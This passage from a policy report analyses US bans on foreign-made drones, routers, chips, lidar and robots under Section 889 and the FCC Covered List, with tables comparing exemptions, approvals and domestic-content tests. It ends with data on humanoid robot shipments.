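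Since 22 December 2025, agencies also may not operate the drones, and recipients of federal grants may not spend that money on them. Unlike Section 889, the Act requires agencies to list any such drones they own in their property records, whatever the drones cost.

The Act's main exemptions let the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice buy and fly the drones for purposes such as research, training and counter-drone work. Other agencies can seek a waiver, which requires approval from the White House budget office. The Act expires after five years.

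The Act improves on Section 889 by requiring the Federal Acquisition Security Council to keep a list of the banned makers in SAM, where contractors can look them up. Buyers under Section 889 have never had an authoritative list of affiliates. The new list does not help a buyer who has a rebranded drone and doesn't know who built it.

### The FCC listing and its four amendments

In December 2024 Congress ordered the FCC to put the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel on the Covered List within a year, unless a national security agency cleared them. On 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC added every drone produced in a foreign country. The industry had expected it to act only on DJI and Autel. The law firm Wiley's alert *In Unexpected, First-Of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) notes that this was the first time the list had included a category of product instead of a named company's products.

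The entry also covers "critical components", including flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. DJI and Autel face a stricter rule than other makers, because their drones stay on the list even if the companies move production to the United States or license a design to an American one.

The FCC amended the drone entry four times in the next seven months, each time after a decision by the Pentagon.

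| Date of change | What the FCC exempted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 | Drones and parts on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, and those that count as domestic under Buy American rules, until 1 January 2027 | The Pentagon had tested the first group for security; the second supports American production |
| 18 March 2026 | Models with a Conditional Approval, starting with four makers | The Pentagon had reviewed each application and found no unacceptable risk |
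| 15 June 2026 | Toy drones, including those with foreign parts | They cannot fly far, carry loads, or collect and send data |
| 21 July 2026 | Extended the January exemptions to 1 January 2028 and removed the end date from Conditional Approvals | The Pentagon found that these drones still posed no unacceptable risk |

The January change exempted drones that meet the Buy American test. According to Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026), a law firm's summary, a drone qualifies if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs. Such a drone would not need an exemption unless the original entry's ban on foreign components could apply to it. The FCC had not defined "produced in a foreign country", and Wiley had asked whether a drone assembled in the United States entirely from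 foreign parts would escape the ban. The Buy American test gave some manufacturers a clear answer but left the term undefined for the rest.

The toy exemption is the only one of the four based on what a machine can do. To qualify, a drone must meet all 12 criteria in an FCC (2026) notice. It can weigh no more than 150 grams and fly for no more than ten minutes, within 100 metres of its operator. It cannot have a camera, a microphone, satellite navigation or an internet connection, and drones made by DJI or Autel do not qualify. The Pentagon reasoned that such a drone lacks the features that make foreign drones a risk. Exempting drones for this reason fits the ban's stated purpose better than exempting them by factory location, but the Pentagon took almost six months to make the distinction.

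The July change removed two deadlines before either arrived. In January the Pentagon had promised to reassess the Blue UAS exemption on 1 January 2027, to see whether imports of those drones were weakening the American industry. It extended the exemption more than five months before that date. January guidance had also limited Conditional Approvals to 12 months, and the first were due to end on 31 December 2026. They now last as long as the maker keeps to its "onshoring plan", its commitment to move production to the United States, and the product passes updated vetting (FCC, 2026).

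All four amendments loosened the ban, but the FCC also considered tightening it. On the day of the July extension, it asked for comments on whether to prohibit the import or sale of foreign military-grade drones, such as those that fly in swarms or carry infrared sensors, except for government use. That would go beyond the existing listing, which affects only new authorizations.

The exemptions did not help the two companies Congress had targeted. DJI can still sell its older models, but it cannot get authorization for new models or for changes to old ones that require new approval. The Pentagon has gradually relaxed only the wider ban on other companies' drones.

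### Routers and Conditional Approvals

The FCC added foreign-made routers to the Covered List on 23 March 2026, with immediate effect. It revised its published answers to common questions eight days later (Turner, Baxenberg and McNeal, 2026, *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer Grade Routers Added to Covered List*). The entry covers consumer-grade routers, including those that internet providers supply to customers, but the FCC has no official list of the models covered.

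Few sellers could avoid the ban by changing suppliers, as Hively (2026) pointed out in July in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*. The government had expected this. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* reports that the security agencies' determination encouraged makers to apply for Conditional Approvals. The first approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, came 22 days after the listing, according to the FCC.

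The FCC (2026) published a full list of approvals on 9 September 2026, and the dates on it can be used to compare drones and routers.

| | Drones | Routers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | 22 December 2025 | 23 March 2026 |
| Makers with an approval by 9 September | 18 | 21 |
| Listing to first approval | 85 days | 22 days |
| Listing to a maker's first approval, median | 155 days | 107 days |
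| Listing to the latest newcomer's approval | 242 days | 170 days |
| How long an approval lasts | No end date since July | Usually about a year and a half |

These intervals run from the date of the listing because the FCC's list gives no application dates. A maker that applied in June and was approved in July would count as having waited four months, so the medians are probably longer than the time the Pentagon took to decide. They also leave out applicants that were still waiting or had failed, so they don't show how likely an application is to succeed.

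The router process started faster, perhaps because the Pentagon had already set up a procedure for drones. Seven router makers received their first approval in July, the busiest month, and two each in August and September. At least one more, EnGenius, followed. It was not on the September list, but Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports its approval.

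The Pentagon also widened several of its approvals. Calix, which supplies equipment to internet providers, received approval for one router on 6 May, four more on 1 June and two product classes on 24 July. Nokia's approval grew from one router to three product lines in three days. Askey and Sagemcom obtained wider approvals within weeks of their first. Other approvals were broad from the start. Netgear's covers most of its consumer range, including cable modems.

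### A ban on places that works like a ban on companies

The router entry applies to any foreign country, but the approvals have mostly gone to companies from the United States, Taiwan and Europe. None of the 21 makers on the September list appears to have its headquarters in mainland China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that the FCC's recent bans on product categories are formally neutral between countries but that most people understand them to target China.

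TP-Link, the clearest case, began in China and may be the largest supplier of wireless routers to American homes and small businesses. In September, its Taiwanese competitor ASUS received an approval that lasts until March 2028, and Oberoi (2026), in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*, called TP-Link a notable holdout. In October, TP-Link offered to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing to win approval for its newest models (Leong, 2026, *TP-Link Plans $1 Billion US Factory To Beat Ban*). On 20 November, it still could not sell its latest routers in the United States (Slashdot, 2026, *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US*, citing Ars Technica).

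The Pentagon may have had other reasons. TP-Link may have applied late or submitted a weaker application than others did, which outsiders cannot check because the FCC does not publish applications. But applicants must disclose their ownership as well as their supply chains, so ownership can count against a company even if it promises to build a factory. If ownership does count, the ban on foreign production in practice requires most companies to obtain a licence and shuts out only a few.

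That arrangement is harder to evade than Section 889, which a company can escape by selling through another brand. A router maker has to show the Pentagon who owns it and where its parts come from before it gets an approval. However, officials decide case by case, and companies cannot easily tell in advance what will satisfy them.

The listing has affected buyers slowly because makers may keep selling any router the FCC authorized before 23 March 2026. TP-Link's difficulty is with Wi-Fi 8, the newest generation. The ban will matter more as older models become obsolete.

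The FCC also had to waive some of the listing's side effects. A listed device cannot receive approval for changes, which could have blocked software updates that fix security flaws. In January the FCC let makers of drones already on the market keep issuing updates, and in March it did the same for routers until at least 1 March 2027. According to Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List*, it did this to avoid leaving consumers with unpatched equipment. The FCC later gave members of two industry associations a one-year waiver to modify foreign-made routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*. One of the associations, ACA Connect, represents smaller providers.

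The same thing happened with power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid. The FCC listed all foreign-made inverters on 28 July 2026, along with robots. On 20 August, 23 days later, it removed those that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic production, on the grounds that the government should not treat them as foreign-produced.

### Speed and checking

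The FCC listings have avoided the delays that affected Section 889's contract rules. *Tip of the Spear*, a law firm's alert (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), calls the method "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". The FCC has to update the list once security agencies send it a determination, and there is no round of public comment. Companies therefore learn what the rule means after it begins to apply. Some questions that a comment period might have settled, such as what counts as production, arose after the drone and router listings had taken effect.

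Checks on these bans are better than under Section 889, but they still start with the seller's word. When the FCC listed robots, it explained that everyone applying for an equipment authorization must certify that the Covered List does not bar the device. For a drone or a router, the applicant is in effect stating where it was produced. The FCC also decided not to require drone and router makers to file the affiliate information it requires from companies named on the list, because it had listed these products by place of production.

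A false statement carries a heavier penalty once a maker has an approval. Under the Pentagon's July determination on drones, an approval ends if the applicant lied or fails to carry out its onshoring plan. But the plans are not public. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), a Wiley alert, noted in March that the FCC had released no details of the applications behind the first approvals. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has opened the factory it promised, so they must rely on the Pentagon to do so.

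The rules also left a gap for components, because the authorization of a finished device did not depend on who made its parts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) told the FCC in August that thousands of authorized devices containing parts from companies on the Covered List remain installed across the country. That figure is imprecise and comes from a think tank that argues for tougher restrictions on China. By December 2025 the FCC had begun to close the gap by deciding that a transmitter module from a listed company can make the product containing it ineligible for authorization, and it was considering whether to extend the rule to other components.

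### Chips and lidar sensors

Two laws restrict parts directly. Section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 bars agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, or their affiliates. It also covers products that use other products containing those chips. SMIC manufactures chips to other companies' designs, while YMTC and CXMT make memory. The ban starts on 23 December 2027, five years after President Biden signed the law, whereas Part A started after one year.

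Congress gave the FAR Council three years, until 23 December 2025, to write the contract rules. As its first public step, the council published an advance notice in May 2024 outlining its early thinking and asking industry for comments. This was a more cautious start than the four interim rules for Section 889, because companies could comment before any rule applied to them.

Chips are hard to trace to their manufacturers because the casing usually carries the name of the company that designed or sold the chip, which may not have made it. A contractor therefore cannot identify the manufacturer by opening the product. It has to ask its supplier, who asks the next supplier, and so on to the factory. Section 5949 lets contractors rely on certificates from their suppliers and does not require an outside audit. This repeats the "reasonable inquiry" approach of Part B, but the supply chain is longer,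 so more people could be mistaken.

Section 5949 also lets agencies keep equipment they acquired before the ban starts, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. Congress limited the corresponding waivers under Section 889 to a single period. The longer notice and renewable waivers reflect how common these chips are in ordinary electronics. Even after five years' warning, a contractor that finds a YMTC memory chip in a laptop in 2028 may have no record of who made the memory in the products it sells.

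The ban on lidar applies only to the Pentagon. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser pulses, and vehicles, drones and robots use them to navigate. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating lidar from certain foreign companies, and names the Chinese manufacturer Hesai. The ban took effect on 30 June 2026, two and a half years after the law passed, with exceptions for purposes such as testing, training and intelligence work.

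Lidar should be easier to trace than chips, because a sensor is usually a separate unit with its maker's name and model number, and a vehicle has only a few of them. But the ban covers equipment already in use, so the Pentagon needs to know which of its vehicles and machines carry the sensors. Its 2019 camera count suggests that such a search depends on staff looking at each machine, and that removal can stall even after they find the equipment.

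### Paying rural carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

The FCC's programme for small phone and internet companies gives the best evidence on what removing equipment costs and how long it takes because, unlike these bans, it has had to deal with large amounts of equipment already installed in working networks.

Congress created the programme in March 2020 and, as Gallagher describes, later provided $1.9 billion for it. On 13 January 2021, the FCC published rules in the Federal Register requiring carriers that receive certain subsidies to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Larger companies had mostly not bought it, so the burden fell on smaller rural carriers, which had chosen Huawei largely because it was cheap.

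Congress provided $1.9 billion, far less than carriers needed. They first asked for about $5.6 billion, and after reviewing their claims the FCC put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion. In July 2022 the FCC told the carriers with the highest priority that it could pay only about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carriers' first requests | About $5.6 billion |
| Cost the FCC accepted | $4.98 billion |
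| Provided in December 2020 | $1.9 billion |
| Shortfall | $3.08 billion |
| Borrowing that Congress authorized in December 2024 | Up to $3.08 billion |

The shortfall slowed the work. A carrier had one year from its first payment to finish, but the FCC could grant six-month extensions, and many carriers asked for them because they could not pay for the rest of the job. Replacing 40 per cent of a network is hard because one maker's radio equipment may not work with another's central systems, and the carrier has to keep serving its customers during the change. In December 2024, four years and nine months after creating the programme, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from an auction of radio frequencies.

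Carriers must certify to the FCC when they have finished removing the equipment, and the number of certifications is a better measure of removal than funding. The funding history does show what happened when the government ordered removal based on a poor estimate. Carriers could not confidently keep the equipment or afford to replace it, and equipment that officials considered a threat stayed in use in the meantime.

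Removal was expensive here because the carriers' main business depended on the equipment. A federal contractor with a few Huawei routers in an office can replace them in an afternoon. The programme's costs are therefore a better guide to bans on equipment that an organization depends on than to bans on equipment it could do without.

### The later bans against the four outcomes

| Ban | Late rules | Widened exemptions | Weak verification | Slow removal |
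|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drone purchases | Yes: contract rule 326 days after the ban | No: main exemptions in the law from the start | Partly: shared list of makers, but rebranding remains possible | Agencies had two years to stop flying them |
| FCC drone listing | No: a day early, but "produced" undefined | Yes: four times in seven months | Partly: Pentagon vetting, but plans not public | Not required; authorized models stay on sale |
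| FCC router listing | No: immediate, with guidance revised after eight days | Yes: at least 22 makers, some with growing approvals | Partly: as for drones | Not required; authorized models stay on sale |
| Chips (Section 5949) | Contract rules due December 2025; advance notice in May 2024 | Too early; renewable waivers in the law | Likely: relies on suppliers' certificates | Not required |
| Military lidar | Ban began 30 June 2026 | Too early; exceptions in the law | Easier than chips, because sensors are separate units | Required, and depends on finding the sensors |
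| Carrier replacement | Money, not rules, came late | Yes: extensions of the one-year deadline | Carriers certify that they have finished | Yes: full funding took nearly five years |

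## What the robot bans say

The FCC's robot listing blocks new models in the same way as its drone and router listings, but the FCC uses a different test to decide which machines are foreign. That test comes from federal purchasing law and depends on where a company builds the robot and how much of the cost of its parts is American. The tests in the bills in Congress depend on which company makes the robot, so a robot can pass the FCC's test and fail theirs.

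### Which robots are on the list

A White House interagency group sent the FCC a national security determination on 27 July 2026, and the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List the next day. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition. A robot must meet all four of these conditions:

- It moves on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
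- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), counting any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands.

The weight includes the dock, so a three-pound robot vacuum with a two-pound dock is over the limit. The network condition excludes few robots, since ordinary Wi-Fi is far faster than 200 kilobits per second. Software running on a remote server also counts, so a maker cannot avoid the listing by moving the robot's AI model to the cloud.

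The definition mentions AI model weights, but whether a robot is on the list depends entirely on its hardware, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out. An American-built robot that runs a Chinese AI model is therefore not covered.

The FCC has since confirmed, in published answers to questions, that the definition includes household robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). On 20 August the FCC added that the definition may include automated guided vehicles, the carts that carry goods along set routes in warehouses, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

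The definition excludes drones, underwater vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, medical devices and fixed robots such as arms bolted to a factory floor. An arm on a mobile base does count, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*. The definition also excludes "connected vehicles", which the Commerce Department regulates under a separate rule. Commerce's rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, but the FCC's exclusion has no weight limit, so neither currently covers a heavy driverless lorry.

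The listing's exemption for federal agencies is broad. The FCC fact sheet does not limit it to models the FCC has already authorized, so, read literally, a federal agency can buy a new Chinese humanoid that a private warehouse cannot, even though the government's own security agencies judged these machines an unacceptable risk. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) cautions that other procurement rules still apply, and that some federal contracts may contain their own bans on Covered List equipment.

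### When a robot counts as foreign

A robot is foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American test, which also exempts some drones. To pass the test, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and a minimum share of its components, by cost, must be American. *25.101 General*, the FAR section that contains the test, sets that share at 65 per cent for items delivered from 2024 to 2028 and 75 per cent from 2029.

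The 2029 figure is almost certainly 75 per cent. The determination adopts the definition in the regulation, which has no 70 per cent step, and Sidley, Steptoe, Crowell & Moring and Morrison Foerster all give 75. K&L Gates gives 70 and attributes it to the FCC's published answers.

The government counted a router as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design, took place abroad. A robot designed abroad can still count as domestic if the maker builds it in the United States from mostly American parts. Such a robot is not on the list, so it needs no approval from the Pentagon. Domestic drones have only a temporary exemption.

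The FCC counts parts from allies as foreign because it adopted the civilian version of the Buy American test, not the Pentagon's, which gives credit for components from certain partner countries. Morgan Lewis says parts of unknown origin generally count as foreign too. Under Section 889, by contrast, a firm benefits from gaps in its records.

The same FAR section may exempt many robots from the parts requirement. It waives the requirement for "commercially available off-the-shelf" items, which are goods that companies sell widely to the public and offer to the government unchanged. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster treat the waiver as part of the test. If they are right, a company could assemble a popular household robot in the US entirely from Chinese parts and sell it without approval. But K&L Gates, citing the FCC's answers, writes that a device qualifies only if American parts exceed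 the threshold.

There are good arguments for both readings. The waiver concerns government acquisitions, and an application to the FCC is not one. A new model also has no sales when its maker applies, so it is hard to call it widely sold. But the determination refers to the whole paragraph of the FAR that contains the waiver. Whether the waiver applies determines whether the listing restricts foreign parts in consumer robots or only foreign assembly.

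### Approval by the Pentagon

A robot that fails the test needs a Conditional Approval from the Pentagon, which weighs the security risk, the resilience of the supply chain and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. The Department of Homeland Security can also grant these approvals for drones, routers and inverters, but not for robots.

According to Steptoe and Morgan Lewis, an application must contain:

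- the company's owners down to 5 per cent stakes, the nationality of its directors, and any foreign government financing or influence;
- a full bill of materials, with the country of origin of every component, the design and the software;
- the share of the supply chain in each country, and any part with a single supplier;
- a dated plan for American manufacturing, with planned investment, new jobs and added factory space in square feet.

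A company officer must certify the application, and the company must report its progress every quarter. If it knowingly breaks the terms or misrepresents material facts, it loses the approval and can never apply again. The guidance sets no deadline for the Pentagon's decision. Morrison Foerster thinks a company whose supply chain relies heavily on China has very little chance of approval, whatever it promises to build in the United States.

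Applications for approval close on 1 January 2028, a year before the domestic-content threshold rises to 75 per cent. A company whose robots are 70 per cent American needs no approval in 2027 but will need it for any new model in 2029. By then it will be too late to apply, unless the government extends the deadline as it did for some drone exemptions. The company might not find out until the FCC refuses its next model.

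The approvals that the FCC announced in August covered drones and routers but no robots.

### Robots that were already on sale

As with routers, whether a model may stay on sale depends on when it was authorized. A model that was already in a warehouse but had no authorization on 28 July 2026 is on the list.

Sellers face a larger problem when they change a model they already sell. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived its rules so that software and firmware updates could continue, as it had for drones and routers. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026).

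This waiver does not cover hardware. A maker that wants to replace a discontinued motor or fit a better camera may need permission, so Morrison Foerster expects the listing to hurt companies when they update their products, not through their current stock. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC granted the first such permission for a robot in October. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported that it went to Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories. The FCC has not settled permanent rules on changes to older equipment, so other companies will probably have to request permission individually.

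### Parts made by companies on the Covered List

On 22 July, six days before it listed robots, the FCC adopted a rule on parts. Under the rule, it refuses to authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the Covered List. In practice, these components are chips and other parts that process data, so a bare motor or a metal frame would presumably not count. The rule took effect on 13 October and applies to new applications. Later that month, the FCC used it to bar two products that contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

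The rule has two limits that matter for robots. First, it applies only if the company that made the part could not get an authorization for the finished product. A Hikvision processor would therefore disqualify certain surveillance equipment, but not necessarily every machine with a camera. Second, it applies only to parts from companies the list names. The robot listing names no companies, so a control board from a Chinese robot maker such as Unitree does not trigger the rule.

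*Covered List Roundup* notes that companies have no central list of suppliers whose parts are banned. Buyers subject to Section 889 have had the same problem with affiliates of the banned companies since 2019.

Alongside the rule, the FCC proposed several measures, including a requirement that applicants disclose bills of materials for hardware and software, which the FCC could use to check a company's statement. Companies may now import up to 4,000 units of a device for research and development without an equipment authorization, and the FCC also proposed cutting that limit to 40 for foreign-produced robots.

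The present allowance equals more than a quarter of all humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, so it is very unlikely to have constrained anyone. Forty machines would be enough for most university laboratories but might not be enough for a company that trains AI models on data from a large fleet. That company could still buy any robot model with an earlier authorization.

### The Senate bill

The American Security Robotics Act would bar federal agencies from using ground robots manufactured or assembled by certain foreign-linked companies. The FCC listing does not restrict agencies' use of robots. The Senate draft covers any company based in a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), any company that the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Homeland Security finds to be under such a government's influence or control, and the subsidiaries and affiliates of either.

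The bill's definition of a robot resembles the FCC's but has no minimum weight and does not require a sensor or a network link. The definition includes the machine, its payload and any separate controller. The draft does not specify whether the ban applies if a covered company makes only the payload or the controller. Since the test is who made or assembled the system, an American robot with a Chinese camera on its back would probably be allowed under the bill.

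The bill contains three prohibitions with different starting dates.

| Prohibition | Starts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Buying covered robots | On enactment | Federal agencies |
| Operating them | One year later | Federal agencies, including through a contract for a robot's services |
| Spending federal money on buying or operating them | One year later | Contractors, universities, states and anyone else with federal funds |

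The one-year delay does not apply to purchases, so the purchase ban would begin before the FAR Council had time to write a contract rule, as happened with the federal drone ban.

The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could exempt themselves if a purchase or use was in the national interest and met one of two further conditions. The first was that its sole purpose was counter-terrorism, counterintelligence, protective work, a criminal or national security investigation, or research, training or testing related to cybersecurity, electronic warfare or robot technology. The second was that the department showed the robot could no longer exchange data with a covered company and posed no cybersecurity risk.

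No other agency has an exemption, and the draft includes no waiver procedure. This would affect universities most. Once the ban on federal funding took effect, a laboratory could not use a National Science Foundation grant to run a Unitree robot dog that it already owned. A laboratory doing the same research on a Pentagon grant might be able to, if the Secretary of Defense exempted it.

### The House defence bill

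The House's defence bill, H.R. 8800, is narrower. Section 163 binds only the Pentagon and, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), targets "foreign adversary" humanoids. It would not cover four-legged robots, which armed forces have been quicker to try, unless the final version adds them.

The House and Senate versions were still separate in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared them, so the final text could differ from both.

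The House bill would require the Pentagon to begin deciding whether to impose a nationwide ban, and this may matter more. A decision against particular companies could put them on the Covered List by name. Most of their new models are already on the list as foreign-produced, but naming the companies would add the robots they build in the United States and apply the parts rule to their processors and control boards.

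### The clauses beside Section 889

| | Section 889 | FCC robot listing | Senate robot bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Five named companies and their affiliates; the Secretary of Defense can add others | Any robot that is not a domestic end product | Robots made or assembled by companies tied to four countries |
| Parts | A named company's part, if the product needs it or it is critical technology | Share of total component cost | No test |
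| Equipment already owned | Agencies may keep using it | Owners may keep using it | Agencies must stop after one year |
| Waivers | Agency heads (now expired); Director of National Intelligence | Pentagon approval; applications until January 2028 | Exemptions for four departments |
| Contractors' own use | Part B bars contracts with users | Not affected | Barred only where federal money pays for it |
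| Proof | Bidder's statement after a reasonable inquiry | Applicant's statement, which requires a cost calculation | None specified |

Section 889 applies regardless of a part's value, so a $30 camera module can make a $50,000 system illegal. The FCC listing depends only on value, and who supplied the part matters only if the parts rule applies. A company complying with both has to keep two sets of records on the same components, one of who made them and one of where they came from and what they cost.

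The Senate bill's limit on federal money is broader than Part A but narrower than Part B. A contractor could not use Chinese robots on a federal project, but it could use them in its own warehouse to serve other customers, much as under the federal drone ban.

None of these measures requires an independent check of the seller's statement. Sidley notes that an applicant's certification to the FCC now includes a conclusion about Buy American law. Penalties for selling unauthorized equipment include fines and seizure, and wilful violations can lead to prosecution.

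### One robot under each test

A hypothetical example shows where the tests give different results. An American company builds a humanoid in Ohio that patrols government buildings at night. Its parts cost $20,000, and it sells for $32,000.

| Part | Maker | Cost | American? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg motors and gearboxes | US company, made in Michigan | $6,000 | Yes |
| Main computer | US company, made in Texas | $5,200 | Yes |
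| Frame, covers and wiring | US company, made in Ohio | $3,200 | Yes |
| Arm and hand motors | Chinese company that no ban names | $3,400 | No |
| Battery | Japanese company, made in Japan | $1,300 | No |
| Cameras | Dahua, made in China | $600 | No |
| Small sensors and connectors | Unknown | $300 | Counts as foreign |

The American parts cost $14,400, or 72 per cent of the total, so the robot passes the FCC's test until the end of 2028. It fails in 2029, when the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Swapping the Dahua cameras for American ones at the same price would bring the share to exactly 75 per cent, but the share must exceed the threshold. If the American cameras cost $700, the share would be 75.1 per cent and the robot would pass. The Pentagon's version of the test counts Japanese parts as well, which would put the original robot at 78.5 per cent.

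The regulation sets the threshold as a share of the cost of all the components. K&L Gates describes it as a share of the device's total value, and Morrison Foerster as a share of the cost of the finished product. Measured against the selling price of $32,000, the American share would be only 45 per cent.

Section 889, by contrast, bars agencies from buying the robot because of its Dahua cameras. The cameras make up 3 per cent of the cost of the parts, but the law names Dahua, the robot guards government buildings, and it cannot work without the cameras. If the cameras contain a processor, the FCC's parts rule would probably block the robot's authorization, which would stop sales to private customers too. The Senate bill would allow the purchase because an American company assembles the robot.

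The results change if the company alters one thing at a time. Every version below except the original uses Japanese cameras that cost the same as Dahua's.

| Version | Section 889, Part A | FCC listing, to 2028 | FCC parts rule | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Dahua cameras | Fails | Passes (72%) | Probably fails | Passes |
| Japanese cameras | Passes | Passes (72%) | Passes | Passes |
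| Chinese leg motors at $2,500 | Passes | Fails (51%) | Passes | Passes |
| Assembled in Mexico by the same company | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Assembled in Ohio by a Chinese company's subsidiary | Passes | Passes (72%) | Passes | Fails |

A robot with Chinese leg motors fails the test in the FCC listing whatever the motors cost. Even if they were free, American parts would make up only 60 per cent of the remaining cost. Switching to Chinese motors does not change the result of any other test in the table. The company could get around the problem by buying complete legs from a Michigan supplier that builds them around the same motors. The Buy American rules are based on the parts that go directly into the finished product, so the whole leg could count as American if the supplier's work amounted to manufacturing. The robot would then be 72 per cent American again, even though it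 still contained the Chinese motors.

The Chinese subsidiary is the most awkward case for the FCC listing. Its robot is a domestic end product, so the company needs no approval and does not have to show the Pentagon who owns it, as TP-Link does for its newest routers. A Chinese robot maker that built a US factory and bought mostly American parts could therefore sell to private customers unless the government named it, but the Senate bill would bar it from selling to federal agencies if it passed.

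If the off-the-shelf waiver applies, the FCC listing would also allow the version with Chinese leg motors. Of the five, the listing would then bar only the robot from Mexico.

### The case for the bans and the objections

The determination behind the FCC listing argues that someone could hack networked robots, spy through them or take control of them, and that relying on foreign supply is dangerous in itself, whatever the quality of the machines. K&L Gates describes the incidents that the determination relies on for the security argument. In early 2026 a flaw gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. A September 2025 exploit, reported to affect Unitree robots, let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in back door in foreign four-legged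 robots.

These incidents are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for this remedy. The listing leaves authorized models on sale, and owners rely on software updates, which the FCC had to permit by waiver, for protection from known flaws. The domestic-content test does not measure security, so an American-built robot with badly written software passes it without review.

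The supply argument fits the listing better. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the measure, argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment did in telephone networks. It also welcomes the listing as industrial policy, because American manufacturers gain a protected market. Its comparison with telecommunications is fair, because removing Huawei equipment from rural carriers' networks has been expensive.

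The FCC's robot listing took effect at once and applies the same test to Chinese, Japanese and German manufacturers, and to American companies that assemble robots abroad. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which the FCC drew on to define robots, applies only to companies with ties to China or Russia and phases in its bans by model year. K&L Gates warns that earlier listings produced backlogs of applications and that a company can lose months of sales while it waits.

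Chinese manufacturers have the most to lose. In early August, *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reported that they were assessing the effects and feared that the FCC would keep their future products out of the American market. The damage would grow as their current models aged and competitors released new ones.

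## Who makes robots and their parts, and who already uses them

When Part A took effect in 2019, a phone company that gave up Huawei could order similar equipment from Nokia or Ericsson. A buyer who gives up Chinese humanoid robots has far fewer alternatives, because Unitree and AGIBOT alone supplied about two-thirds of the roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Chan reported that total, which comes from the research firm Omdia.

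### How many robots, and from where

Other counts for 2025 differ. In January 2026 Omdia itself expected a total of about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The research firm IDC put it close to 18,000, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. IDC includes machines with a "semi-human form", while Unitree excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its own figure.

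The estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more, but each is higher than any count for the whole of 2025. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives the first estimate, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the rest.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Makers included |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Worldwide |
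| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | Worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | Worldwide |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |

News reports also disagree about China's share, even when citing the same IDC data. TechNode gives 77.9 per cent, while Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives 95. The lower figure probably counts robots sold in China, and the higher one robots made by Chinese companies. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that AGIBOT's 8,600 robots were 35 per cent of the world total and over 45 per cent of the "domestic market". That implies a domestic market of about 19,000 robots, which matches the 77.9 per cent figure. On this reading, buyers outside China received about 5,500 humanoids in six months, at least 4,200 of them from Chinese companies.

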